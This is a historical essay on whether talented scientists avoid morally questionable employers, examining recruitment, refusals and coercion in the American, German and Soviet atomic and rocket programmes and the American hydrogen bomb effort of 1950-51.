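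People give other justifications today, such as the lives that an early Japanese surrender may have saved. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that such reasons seem to have played little or no part in most participants' thinking at the start. That seems right, since in 1943 nobody could know when the bomb would be ready.

### The émigrés and everyone else

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Scientific Exodus* (2014) says that refugees made up a "startling proportion" of the project's most famous names. Hitler's and Mussolini's racial laws had driven out Bethe, Szilard, Edward Teller, Emilio Segrè and Enrico Fermi, whose wife was Jewish. Their share of the leading scientists depends on whom one counts:

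| Group | People | Refugees from Nazi or fascist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer's study group on the bomb, summer 1942 | 6 | 2 |
| Governing Board of Los Alamos, including later members | 10 | 1 |
| Head and first group leaders of the Theoretical Division | 6 | 3 |
| Staff of the British team at Los Alamos | 21 | 5 |

Refugees were most prominent in theoretical physics, where Germany's losses had been heavy. Americans held most of the senior posts in experimental physics, chemistry and ordnance. The refugees had especially strong reasons to fear Hitler, but persecution had brought them to America, so their prominence mainly shows how much talent Germany lost through the dismissals.

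The scientists were also a tiny part of the project. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building and running the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos had almost 4,000 staff by the spring of 1945, about 3 percent of that number. Most of the workforce didn't know what they were making, so they could have joined because they believed in the war, but not because of any opinion about the bomb.

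Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* explains that only scientific recruits could learn anything about the nature of the work, while technicians and administrators had to accept "an unknown place for an unknown purpose". The laboratory found technicians and administrators the hardest to hire, and they were less willing than the scientists to put up with the isolation. Knowing about the bomb seems to have helped recruitment, but this rough comparison can't show whether scientists were attracted by the project's importance, its moral purpose or its scientific interest.

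### Meitner, Rabi and Rotblat

Lise Meitner's refusal is the clearest moral one. After escaping from Berlin in 1938, she worked in Stockholm, where she had little equipment and few collaborators. In 1943 she had the chance to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, including her nephew Frisch. She would have worked in a well-equipped laboratory with old friends, on the largest project in her field. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" She objected to the weapon itself, so the fear of Germany that persuaded Wilson and Rotblat did not persuade her.

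Rabi's reasons were more mixed. Oppenheimer wanted him as associate director, and in Lamperti (2012), *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, Rabi explains that he declined mainly because he thought radar mattered more: "I'm very serious about this war. We could lose it with insufficient radar." He was probably right about the war in Europe, which radar helped to win and which ended before the bomb was ready. His wife also did not want to move, and he disliked the idea of the bomb. He had opposed bombing since he saw photographs of a Japanese attack on a suburb of Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". But his radar work helped Allied aircraft to bomb German cities, and he admitted that he minded this less because the victims were Nazis. Although he refused to join the project full-time, he still advised it, visiting Los Alamos repeatedly as a consultant. He later opposed the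 hydrogen bomb in much stronger terms.

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos around the beginning of 1944. He saw how enormous the American effort was and how far it still had to go, and concluded that Germany could not be matching it while losing the war. In March he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. Late in 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no bomb, he asked to leave. Lamperti calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

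Rotblat discovered that security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to defect to the Soviet Union. He could prove that parts of it were invented, and they let him go in December 1944 on condition that he gave family reasons for leaving and had no further contact with his colleagues. These conditions made his departure much less damaging to the project, because his reason for leaving could not change the minds of colleagues who didn't know it. Wilson, for one, did not know that Rotblat had left on principle.

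None of these three refusals seems to have delayed the bomb. Meitner's nephew and other nuclear physicists were already at Los Alamos, and Rotblat was one of many experimentalists. Rabi was harder to replace, and the laboratory still had no associate director in mid-1943. Even so, it tested a bomb in July 1945, about as early as officials had thought possible. Three people are too few to show what would have happened if many had refused.

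### After Germany's defeat

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but work at Los Alamos continued at the same pace. "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day," Wilson recalled, in a remark Lamperti quotes. If fear of a German bomb had made the work acceptable to the scientists, many of them should have reconsidered once that danger had gone.

Wilson's accounts of this period changed over time. In an essay written 25 years after the first test, he said it had never occurred to him to reconsider his involvement when Germany fell, and none of his friends had raised the question. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes calling a meeting in early 1945 at which about twenty people argued intensely over why they were still making the bomb when the war in Europe was effectively won. Both memories may be partly right, since the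 group may have debated whether the project should continue without anyone seriously considering leaving it.

Oppenheimer had warned Wilson that the meeting could get Wilson into trouble with the security officers, but he came anyway and dominated the discussion. Countries were about to meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and Oppenheimer argued that if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible, they would design a peace that didn't account for them. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it. They concluded that they should finish the bomb for the sake of a lasting peace. Wilson and his colleagues had joined the project to deter Germany, and he later called this new moral reason for the same work a "rationalization".

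The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had a similar effect. He escaped to Sweden in 1943 and then visited Los Alamos as a consultant. Bohr talked constantly about the danger of an arms race, and Wilson called him "almost the conscience of the project". But Bohr also hoped that the bomb might force countries to cooperate, and his visits raised the staff's morale.

Other reasons for staying had less to do with morality. The war against Japan was continuing, and many of the staff had friends or relatives in it. The laboratory was close to finishing, and people were working extremely hard. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman said late in life that he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Leaving also required permission, and a young man who left might have been drafted. Only 90 days passed between Germany's surrender and the attack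 on Hiroshima, which left little time to act, though that excuse is weaker for anyone who had reached the same conclusion as Rotblat the previous winter.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The strongest protests came from Chicago, where scientists had largely finished their part of the work and had more time to talk. James Franck, who had resigned from Göttingen in protest in 1933, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Seaborg. Its report of 11 June 1945, now known as the Franck Report, argued that if the United States attacked Japan with the bomb unannounced, it would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make international control of the bomb harder to achieve. The committee recommended first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

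Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to the Secretary of War with a covering note, which Byers thinks he wrote to weaken the report's effect. On 1 June, the government's main advisory committee on the bomb had already recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible. A panel of four leading physicists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) considered the alternatives and answered within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

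Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Seventy scientists at Chicago signed it. The petition went through official channels so slowly that Truman probably never saw it.

That month Compton commissioned a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory. Of these, 23 wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective, 69 preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 39 wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives watching. Only three thought the United States should keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war. Most of the critics, then, objected to a particular use of the bomb, not to having made it.

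Franck and Szilard could hardly have threatened to stop working, because the Chicago laboratory had already done most of what the army needed. If they had raised the same objections in 1943 and refused to work until they got an answer, Groves might have had to listen, but at that point they were afraid of Germany.

### Fuchs and Hall

Two scientists at Los Alamos acted on their political convictions by separately giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, rather than by resigning or signing a petition. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, arrived with the British team. Theodore Hall was an American who had graduated from Harvard at 18.

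Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to notes from the Soviet secret service's archives, he explained that the Soviet Union was the only country "that could be trusted with such a terrible thing", and that it shouldn't have to face blackmail at a peace conference. Bohr had a similar worry about one country having a monopoly on the bomb, but he took it to Roosevelt and Churchill. Conscience explains Fuchs's case less well. In his 1950 confession, he said that he had subordinated his own standards of decency to the Communist Party, and that his conscience later made him stop.

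The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American design. The historian David Holloway estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so spying may have saved them two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved much time, because the scientists had to check everything they received.

Hiring and retention figures would not have shown this damage, because both men accepted the job, did it well and stayed to the end of the war. The army was wary of left-wing scientists, but it was too short of talent to exclude them all, and Oppenheimer wrote that a communist past did not automatically rule a man out. Staff who doubt their employer's purposes may therefore leak its secrets before any of them resign.

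### The cause, the enemy, the colleagues and the physics

Comparing Los Alamos with the radar laboratory at MIT, which competed with it for physicists, is the best way to judge how much its moral standing helped it recruit. Both laboratories served the same war effort, paid similar salaries and could keep young men out of the army. If anything, radar had the better moral case, since it was saving ships and cities at the time, while many of the radar staff thought the bomb was a "fool's project", according to Bacher, whom Lamperti quotes. Patriotism and hatred of Hitler explain why American physicists were doing war work, but not why Bacher and Bethe left radar for the bomb.

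The two laboratories differed most in their scientific work and in the scale of what they might achieve. For a nuclear physicist, the bomb was the most important problem in the field, and the army had gathered many of the world's best people in one place to work on it. In 1944 Wilson refused several times to head a new research division, until Fermi offered to meet him every Friday to discuss physics. "Everyone has his price, and mine was a few moments each week with Fermi," he wrote in *A Reluctant Division Leader*.

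The moral case still mattered, because some people would have stayed away without it. Rotblat would not have joined without the German threat, and Wilson might not have. But no one knows how many others felt the same way, and most people who accepted the moral case in 1943 did not act when that case changed in 1945.

After Japan surrendered, many of the scientists went back to their universities. Wilson returned to his pacifism and refused to take part in any secret project. He was giving up much less by refusing then, since the war was over and a university could again offer him good physics and good colleagues.

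## Talent in the weapons programmes of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

After the war Robert Wilson could refuse secret work and still have a good career. Scientists under Hitler and Stalin had less freedom to refuse. Both governments killed or imprisoned huge numbers of their own citizens and still found able people to build weapons. These weapons programmes are the main historical evidence against the idea that talented people avoid wicked employers, though some of the scientists thought they were working for a good cause.

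### The German uranium project

In 1939 the German army began to study whether nuclear fission could produce a weapon. It took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and told the Dutch director, the Nobel laureate Peter Debye, to do war work or leave the country, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Debye left, and the army put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Werner Heisenberg, also a Nobel laureate, was at first an adviser and became director in 1942.

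The historian David Holloway mentions an estimate that the German project employed perhaps 1,000 people in all (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, names Heisenberg and the chemist Paul Harteck as its most important scientists. Heisenberg worked on reactor theory with help from Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, while Harteck worked on separating uranium isotopes and making heavy water for reactors. They knew that reactors and isotope separation were two routes to a bomb, but Walker (2014), in *Eine Waffenschmiede*, finds that they were ambivalent about their work.

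The German scientists had several reasons for taking part. The army drafted Heisenberg and others into the project when war broke out. Research was also far safer than fighting, though Paul Müller, a young theorist at the Berlin institute, still had to join the army and died on the Russian front in 1942, aged 26. Diebner said he had stayed in the Nazi Party because only members would get good jobs if Germany won.

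Weiss argues in *Scientific blinders* that the physicists cared most about advancing German physics, and points out that they worked even harder once Germany was clearly losing. Walther Gerlach, who took over administration of the project in late 1943, said he had wanted to save German physics and German physicists. Heisenberg thought Gerlach was the only one in the group who had really wanted a German victory.

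Much of this evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations. Ryan Dahn warns in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) that the listeners transcribed only what they thought important and then reused the discs. Apart from a few passages, only an English translation survives. The scientists were captives whose country had just lost a war, with good reason to present their wartime work favourably.

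On 6 August 1945, after hearing about Hiroshima, the German physicists held at Farm Hall began to discuss why Germany had not built a bomb. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records Weizsäcker suggesting that the physicists had not wanted to build one, "on principle". Otto Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. Later that night Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, called the idea absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Bagge also recalled a September 1939 meeting at which the physicists Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger had insisted that the work must be done. Weizsäcker answered that half the people there had been against it.

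Two days after the news, the group agreed on a memorandum about its wartime work, in which it wrote that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on uranium, later called this account the *Lesart*, or "version". After the war it grew into a claim that the Germans had been morally superior to the Americans because they had chosen not to make a bomb.

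### Why Germany did not build a bomb

One explanation is that Germany had driven out the people it needed. Rudolf Peierls, for example, who worked out with Otto Frisch how little uranium a bomb would need, had once been Heisenberg's assistant. But by 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton in Leningrad had made a similar calculation, starting from a paper that Peierls had published, and put the amount at 10 kilograms. German physicists could presumably have done the same. The dismissals may have mattered mainly because they left fewer people able to challenge Heisenberg when he didn't do the calculation.

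Others blame the failure on scientific error. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the American search for the German project, thought Heisenberg's group had misunderstood how a bomb worked. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg was confused about how much uranium-235 a bomb required, and Hahn reminded him that he had once given a much smaller amount. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Hans Bethe's milder conclusion that Heisenberg did not know critical facts about a bomb but could have worked them out if he had tried. Walker attributes much of the confusion to how little news the Germans had about the American bomb and to their wish to believe that they had not fallen so far behind.

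Walker's own explanation is that German officials and scientists expected to win the war quickly, before a bomb could be ready. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years. When Speer asked Heisenberg what he needed, Heisenberg asked for very little money, and Speer concluded that the scientists weren't serious. The government kept paying for reactor research but did not build an industry to make bombs. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers.

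The 1942 decision seems the best explanation, since even a perfect calculation would not have given Germany the factories, and Allied bombers would probably have attacked any it built. The other two may still help explain the decision. Speer never got an estimate like the one from Frisch and Peierls that had encouraged the British.

Holloway suggests that Heisenberg may have failed to work the problem out because he wasn't eager enough, not because he sabotaged the project. If so, moral doubt could have harmed the project without keeping anyone out of it, because a scientist can take the job and do less than his best. The evidence is too weak to show that this happened. Heisenberg could instead have lacked urgency because he believed a bomb was years away.

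### Peenemünde

The rocket programme shows that the same government could staff a very large technical project when it wanted to. Wernher von Braun and his colleagues developed the V-2, a long-range missile, at the army's research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. According to *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010), engineers of this generation readily offered their services because many had been out of work under the Weimar Republic, which had little money for ambitious research, and because they resented the restrictions that the Treaty of Versailles placed on Germany. The Nazi government gave them jobs, prestige and enormous budgets without insisting that they share its ideology.

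Rockets were also very expensive and had no commercial use, so an engineer who wanted to build large ones needed an army to pay for them. Von Braun later said he had only wanted to reach the moon. The Gestapo briefly arrested him after learning that he had said in private that his main aim was space. The arrest supports his account of his motives, but his rockets killed people regardless of those motives.

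After British bombers hit Peenemünde in 1943, the programme moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp assembled the missiles. Thousands of them died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. The leading engineers visited the tunnels regularly and saw the conditions. Walter Dornberger, the officer responsible for the rockets, and Arthur Rudolph, a senior engineer, had asked for prisoners. Mick finds that the engineers were mainly interested in raising production. They told themselves that they were serving their country and that the government was responsible for how it used their inventions.

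Unlike the uranium scientists, these engineers could not later say they had never produced a weapon. They had seen the harm themselves, yet the programme kept the people it needed. Forced labour also let it expand without persuading ordinary workers to join.

### The Soviet bomb and its scientists

The Soviet project began on a small scale in September 1942, when Stalin approved research into a uranium bomb. A few months later the government put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. He had been protecting ships from magnetic mines, and he was reluctant because he doubted that a bomb could help in the current war. Holloway does not think Kurchatov's doubts were moral. After Hiroshima, Soviet physicists felt that the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built and used the bomb first.

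The bombing of Hiroshima made the Soviet bomb project the state's highest priority. Stalin gave overall control to Lavrenty Beria, the former chief of the secret police, and told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and another 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Kapitsa's son told PBS that the government had brought useful young scientists back from the front during the war.

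Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory from 1946, had little reason to support the regime. His father had died in one of Stalin's labour camps, according to The Independent. He was also Jewish, had a doctorate from Cambridge, and had a mother in Jerusalem, all of which were dangerous in Stalin's last years. But he and Zeldovich had been studying nuclear chain reactions since 1939, before their government took much interest, and the bomb project gave them almost unlimited resources to continue.

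Being useful to the programme also protected scientists. When party officials investigated the physicist Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria let him stay. A secret policeman once told Khariton that he received many letters denouncing him but believed none of them. One personnel report criticised Khariton for paying too much attention to people's professional qualifications and too little to their politics.

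Fear motivated the scientists as well as these privileges. Soviet physicists told a story that Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, and that when it succeeded he gave the highest honours to the men he would have had shot. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the story shows what the scientists thought might happen to them.

Andrei Sakharov left the fullest account of his reasons for working on the hydrogen bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he turned down the atomic project in 1946 and 1947 because he did not want to leave fundamental physics or his teacher, Igor Tamm. In 1948 the government assigned Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov joined along with several of Tamm's other students. He later wrote that he had no real choice about taking part, but that he put energy into the work of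 his own accord.

In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Andrei Sakharov recalls that the "superb physics" of weapons work attracted him, but that his "inner certainty that this work was indispensable" mattered most. He believed that his country needed a deterrent and that the world was safer with two nuclear powers than with one. He knew about some of Stalin's crimes and refused to join the Communist Party because of its past. At the time he still saw the Soviet state as a first attempt at a better society, though he later compared it to a cancer cell.

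Sakharov's case is consistent with the claim that scientists prefer employers they think are right. In 1948 he judged the Soviet bomb to be morally acceptable, and he worked harder because of it. But his judgement rested partly on propaganda and on ignorance of what the government had done. His case therefore also shows that a state can win undeserved approval from its scientists by controlling what they know.

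### Prison institutes

The Soviet Union also used scientists and engineers whose loyalty it had not won. Its prison research institutes, called *sharashki*, put convicted specialists to work in their own fields. Andrei Tupolev designed a bomber in one of them during the war. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined Tupolev's prison bureau after surviving a labour camp in Kolyma.

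The atomic project used prisoners in the same way. *German Specialists in Soviet Atomic Project* (Guskova, 2012) describes convicted Soviet specialists who worked alongside German scientists. The best known was Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a geneticist who had worked in Berlin throughout the war. The police sent him to a camp, where he nearly starved, before officials moved him to a laboratory in the Urals to study radiation. Prisoners also built many of the atomic towns. The authorities wanted skilled workers for this and found them among Soviet citizens whom the Germans had deported for forced labour, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

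Most employers have to offer a reluctant researcher more to recruit him, but the Soviet state could instead make his alternative worse. A physicist who would have demanded a very high salary to work for Stalin might do it for regular meals if he would otherwise be cutting timber in a northern labour camp.

### What Kapitsa's refusal cost him

Pyotr Kapitsa was a low-temperature physicist who had spent years at Cambridge. In August 1945 he became one of only two scientists on the nine-member committee that Stalin set up to oversee the bomb project. He soon quarrelled with Beria. In November he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score, and asked to leave the committee. Stalin released him in December.

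In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's Government* (1991), Kozhevnikov disputes the common later belief that Kapitsa refused to build the bomb on moral grounds. In his letters, Kapitsa complained that the project tried too many methods at once and gave scientists too little authority. He wanted a single scientific leader, chosen for past accomplishments, and probably had himself in mind. His offer to resign may have been a bid for more power. The New York Review of Books likewise reports that he thought his country would need the bomb, and that he objected to the part of the project his institute had received.

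Kapitsa may have come to object to weapons work later. In Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Stalin's successor Nikita Khrushchev remembers him refusing to have anything to do with military matters. But while he was in disgrace, Kapitsa had tried to interest Soviet leaders in the military uses of his new research, so he probably had no settled objection to weapons.

In August 1946 the government removed Kapitsa from the agency that ran the country's oxygen production, which used a process he had invented, and from the institute he had founded. He did small experiments at his country house. Moscow University took one chair from him in 1947 and another in 1950, the second apparently because he had missed the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. His position improved only after Beria's arrest in 1953, and he became director of his institute again in 1955.

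Anatoly Aleksandrov, a capable physicist who also worked on the bomb, had taken over the institute in 1946. The first Soviet bomb exploded in 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had first planned, but Holloway blames the delay on technical trouble with plutonium and enriched uranium. Kapitsa's fame may have saved him from something worse than losing his posts. A less eminent physicist who criticised Beria could expect no such protection, though a few people quietly avoided the project without punishment, as Sakharov did twice.

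### Spies and German uranium

Espionage reduced the original work that Soviet scientists had to do. A report by British scientists that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Beria suspected a trick, and the government did not act on it. Kurchatov saw it about a year later and recognised at once that good physicists had written it. Khariton and Kurchatov later copied the stolen American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

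Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where the information came from. Some thought that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and many admired what they took to be his scientific intuition. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Yuri Smirnov reject the claim that spies rather than physicists made the first Soviet bomb. They have a point, since it took first-rate physicists to check and use the stolen results, and Sakharov's first design for a hydrogen bomb seems to have owed nothing to spies. But a country that can copy a rival's work needs fewer first-rate physicists. The Soviet Union also gained from its perceived legitimacy through Fuchs and Hall, without hiring anyone.

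The Soviet project needed uranium at least as urgently as talent. Oleynikov (2000) reports in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that Soviet search teams brought back about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany in 1945. Khariton and a colleague found more than 100 tons of it. Kurchatov believed the German uranium had saved the project a year.

### The Germans who went to the Soviet Union

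Soviet officials also brought in German specialists. Mick counts around 3,000 who went to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947, most of them without a university degree. About 400 were recruited for atomic work, according to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive.

Some German atomic scientists went to the Soviet Union willingly. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Heinz Barwich said he went because he was 33 and unemployed, with three small children and a fourth on the way. Other recruits were hungry, and the regular food parcels sent to their relatives in Germany mattered a great deal to them.

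Volunteering was often hard to distinguish from coercion. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists in secret-police uniform asked Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on making uranium metal, to join them in Berlin for a few days of discussion. He came home ten years later, having received the Soviet Union's highest honour. Manfred von Ardenne agreed to set up an institute and flew to Moscow to sign the contract. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, nearly 100 soldiers arrived to pack up his Berlin laboratory.

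Von Ardenne later said that he had worked on the Soviet bomb to preserve peace by creating a balance of power. Mick finds this hard to believe, because von Ardenne had first offered his services to the Americans and lost that option when the Red Army reached Berlin before them. People with little choice still like to have a moral reason for what they do, so memoirs are poor evidence of whether the reason came before the decision or after it.

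Most of the 3,000 had no choice. On the night of 21 to 22 October 1946, soldiers put some 2,300 specialists and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. Many had been working in Soviet-run laboratories in East Germany and did not want to leave. Korolev opposed using the rocket engineers among them, whom he saw as possible competitors, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

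At first many of the deportees worked hard, hoping to earn their return. Then they noticed that each finished project led to another, and that good ideas made the Soviets less willing to release them. After 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities, and most of the specialists did what their managers required but stopped suggesting anything new. Being held by force gave them a reason to hide their ability. Disapproval of Stalin seems to have mattered less. One specialist who openly kept his Nazi beliefs said he did not care which country he worked for as long as he had a job and an income. Another, who complained of living among enemies, still worked well.

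### Operation Paperclip

The United States also hired German specialists through Operation Paperclip, which brought over about 1,600 scientists, engineers and technicians by the end of the 1950s, including von Braun and most of his leading colleagues. Rudolph, who had asked for prisoners at the V-2 factory, later managed the development of the Saturn V moon rocket.

Some American scientists objected to the recruitment. Albert Einstein joined other public figures in a protest to President Truman in December 1946. Early in 1947 Bethe and his Cornell colleague Henri Sack wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most of the recruits were probably convinced Nazis or had worked wholeheartedly with the Nazis, and asked whether hiring them was compatible with American moral standards. The hiring continued, and the army risked little by offending the protesters, because they were mostly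 physicists and it wanted rocket engineers.

The German recruits wanted food, safety and a chance to continue their work. Von Braun tried hard to keep his team together so that he could lead the work of improving the V-2. Oleynikov quotes one specialist's wife, who scolded her husband for accepting $6 a day in America when the family might have lived better even in Russia. In 1946 rocket engineers in the Soviet zone of Germany had better working conditions than those in the United States, where the government had not yet decided what to build.

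Even so, most of the leading German nuclear scientists had moved west by the end of the war, and Holloway says they did not want to go to the Soviet Union. Riehl had also fled west of Berlin, hoping that British or American troops would reach him first. These moves are the best evidence in these cases that a country's reputation affected where scientists wanted to work. But the scientists also feared Soviet soldiers and expected the Western powers to be richer and stronger. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said he could now work with the British and Americans with a good conscience, because Germany would soon be under their influence. Karl Wirtz, his colleague on the reactor experiments, told him this was an opportunist attitude.

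## American physicists who refused the hydrogen bomb and missile defence

American physicists refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and on missile defence in 1985, although most of them accepted their government and some had already built the atomic bomb for it. Because they were not choosing between countries, as German scientists who preferred the West to Stalin in 1945 were, their refusals show more clearly what scientists thought of the work itself. The refusals don't seem to have delayed either project for long.

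### The advice of October 1949

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and others urged the government to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which would release energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and all eight opposed it.

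The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave both technical and moral reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb. Nobody had a reliable design, and only a full test could show whether one worked. But the members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to kill vast numbers of civilians wherever it was used.

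Six of the advisers, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that no one should ever produce it. In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to announce that starting a programme to develop it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles", and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Their language was harsher than the majority's, but their position was less absolute because they made American restraint depend on the Soviet response.

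*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi had changed their minds about the Super before. They supported it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945 and were backing research on it again by 1947. President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. In a poll taken that week, 73 percent of Americans supported building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it.

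### Recruiting for the Super

Teller complained that physicists had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the particles many of them were then studying, and called them back to the weapons laboratories. He had started recruiting the previous autumn. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled Fermi saying that he hoped the bomb would fail and would not help build it. By Teller's account, Hans Bethe first agreed to come. Bethe soon decided against it, and in February 1950 he wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He added that he might reconsider if war broke out.

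In March Bradbury wrote to the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Two days later he told the commission that Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come either, though he might if Conant, still Harvard's president, told him it was appropriate. Bradbury thought that Oppenheimer, Bethe and the physicist Victor Weisskopf were discouraging others by their lack of enthusiasm. Conant had helped persuade hesitant scientists during the war, but neither he nor Oppenheimer did so for the Super.

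Bethe gave a moral reason for refusing, but Bradbury's messages don't explain why Feynman and Schwinger refused. Universities were reluctant to release their best people, and many physicists preferred their own research. Secrecy also hindered recruitment. Bradbury wanted to tell scientists that the project still needed basic theory rather than engineering, which might have made it more attractive, but Truman had forbidden officials to release any more information without his approval.

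John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist on sabbatical in Europe, didn't want to join the hydrogen bomb project at first. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb, and Wheeler left for Los Alamos. Too few theorists would follow him to New Mexico, so in 1951 he set up a group at Princeton. According to Physics and History's *The New Super* (2020), he wrote to or telephoned 120 prominent theoretical physicists, and only one, the astrophysicist Louis Henyey, responded. Feynman declined again, even after Wheeler told him that there was at least a 40 percent chance of war by September and that he could make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country.

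Wheeler filled most of the remaining places with physicists who were not yet well known. One of them, Ken Ford, travelled to New York in the evenings to run calculations on an IBM machine after the staff had gone home. In June 1951 the government's advisers met at Princeton to consider a new design for the bomb. Ford passed his latest results to Wheeler through the window of the conference room, and they helped to convince the advisers that the design would work.

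Los Alamos also recruited new scientists, and its Theoretical Division grew from 22 to 35 of them during 1950, according to Bethe (1989) in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954. He attributes the growth to the graduate programmes that universities had expanded after the war. When he visited in April 1950 to defend the committee's advice, he met "almost universal hostility". Most of the Super's critics had stayed in the universities, while its supporters were at the laboratory, much as Sherwin Rosen's model of clean and dirty jobs would predict.

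When the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to act as consultants. Bethe explains in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he mainly hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb was impossible, because he thought such a proof would make the United States safer than having the bomb. Fermi also went to Los Alamos that summer to work on the problem. Two of the most eminent refusers had therefore stayed away for less than a year.

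### Missing people or a missing idea

In early 1950 Teller planned to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. To start the reaction he needed some tritium, a much rarer form that reactors had to produce in place of material for ordinary bombs. That year the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, with one assistant, recalculated how much tritium the bomb would need and found that Teller's group had badly underestimated it. The commission's chairman told Congress in November that each hydrogen bomb might mean making 100 to 150 fewer ordinary ones. Ulam and Fermi also found that the reaction would probably die out even if it started.

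Ulam and Teller found a way round these problems in a joint report of 9 March 1951, and Teller completed the design within a month. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) explains that the design used the X-rays from a fission bomb to squeeze the hydrogen fuel to a very high density before heating it. Earlier designers had tried to get rid of those X-rays. The United States tested a device built on this principle on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT.

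People disagreed about whether the refusals had delayed the bomb, and the question became important in 1954, at the commission's hearing on whether Oppenheimer could be trusted with secrets. Teller testified that Oppenheimer and others could have made a great difference in 1945 by giving the project "moral support — not even their own work, just moral support". In the exchange that Time's *National Affairs* reprints, he estimated that Los Alamos could then have kept enough people to build the bomb about four years earlier. The chemist Wendell Latimer, who had campaigned for the Super, said scientists had at first received the idea well. According to Time, he thought Oppenheimer was the source of the opposition that built up within a few weeks.

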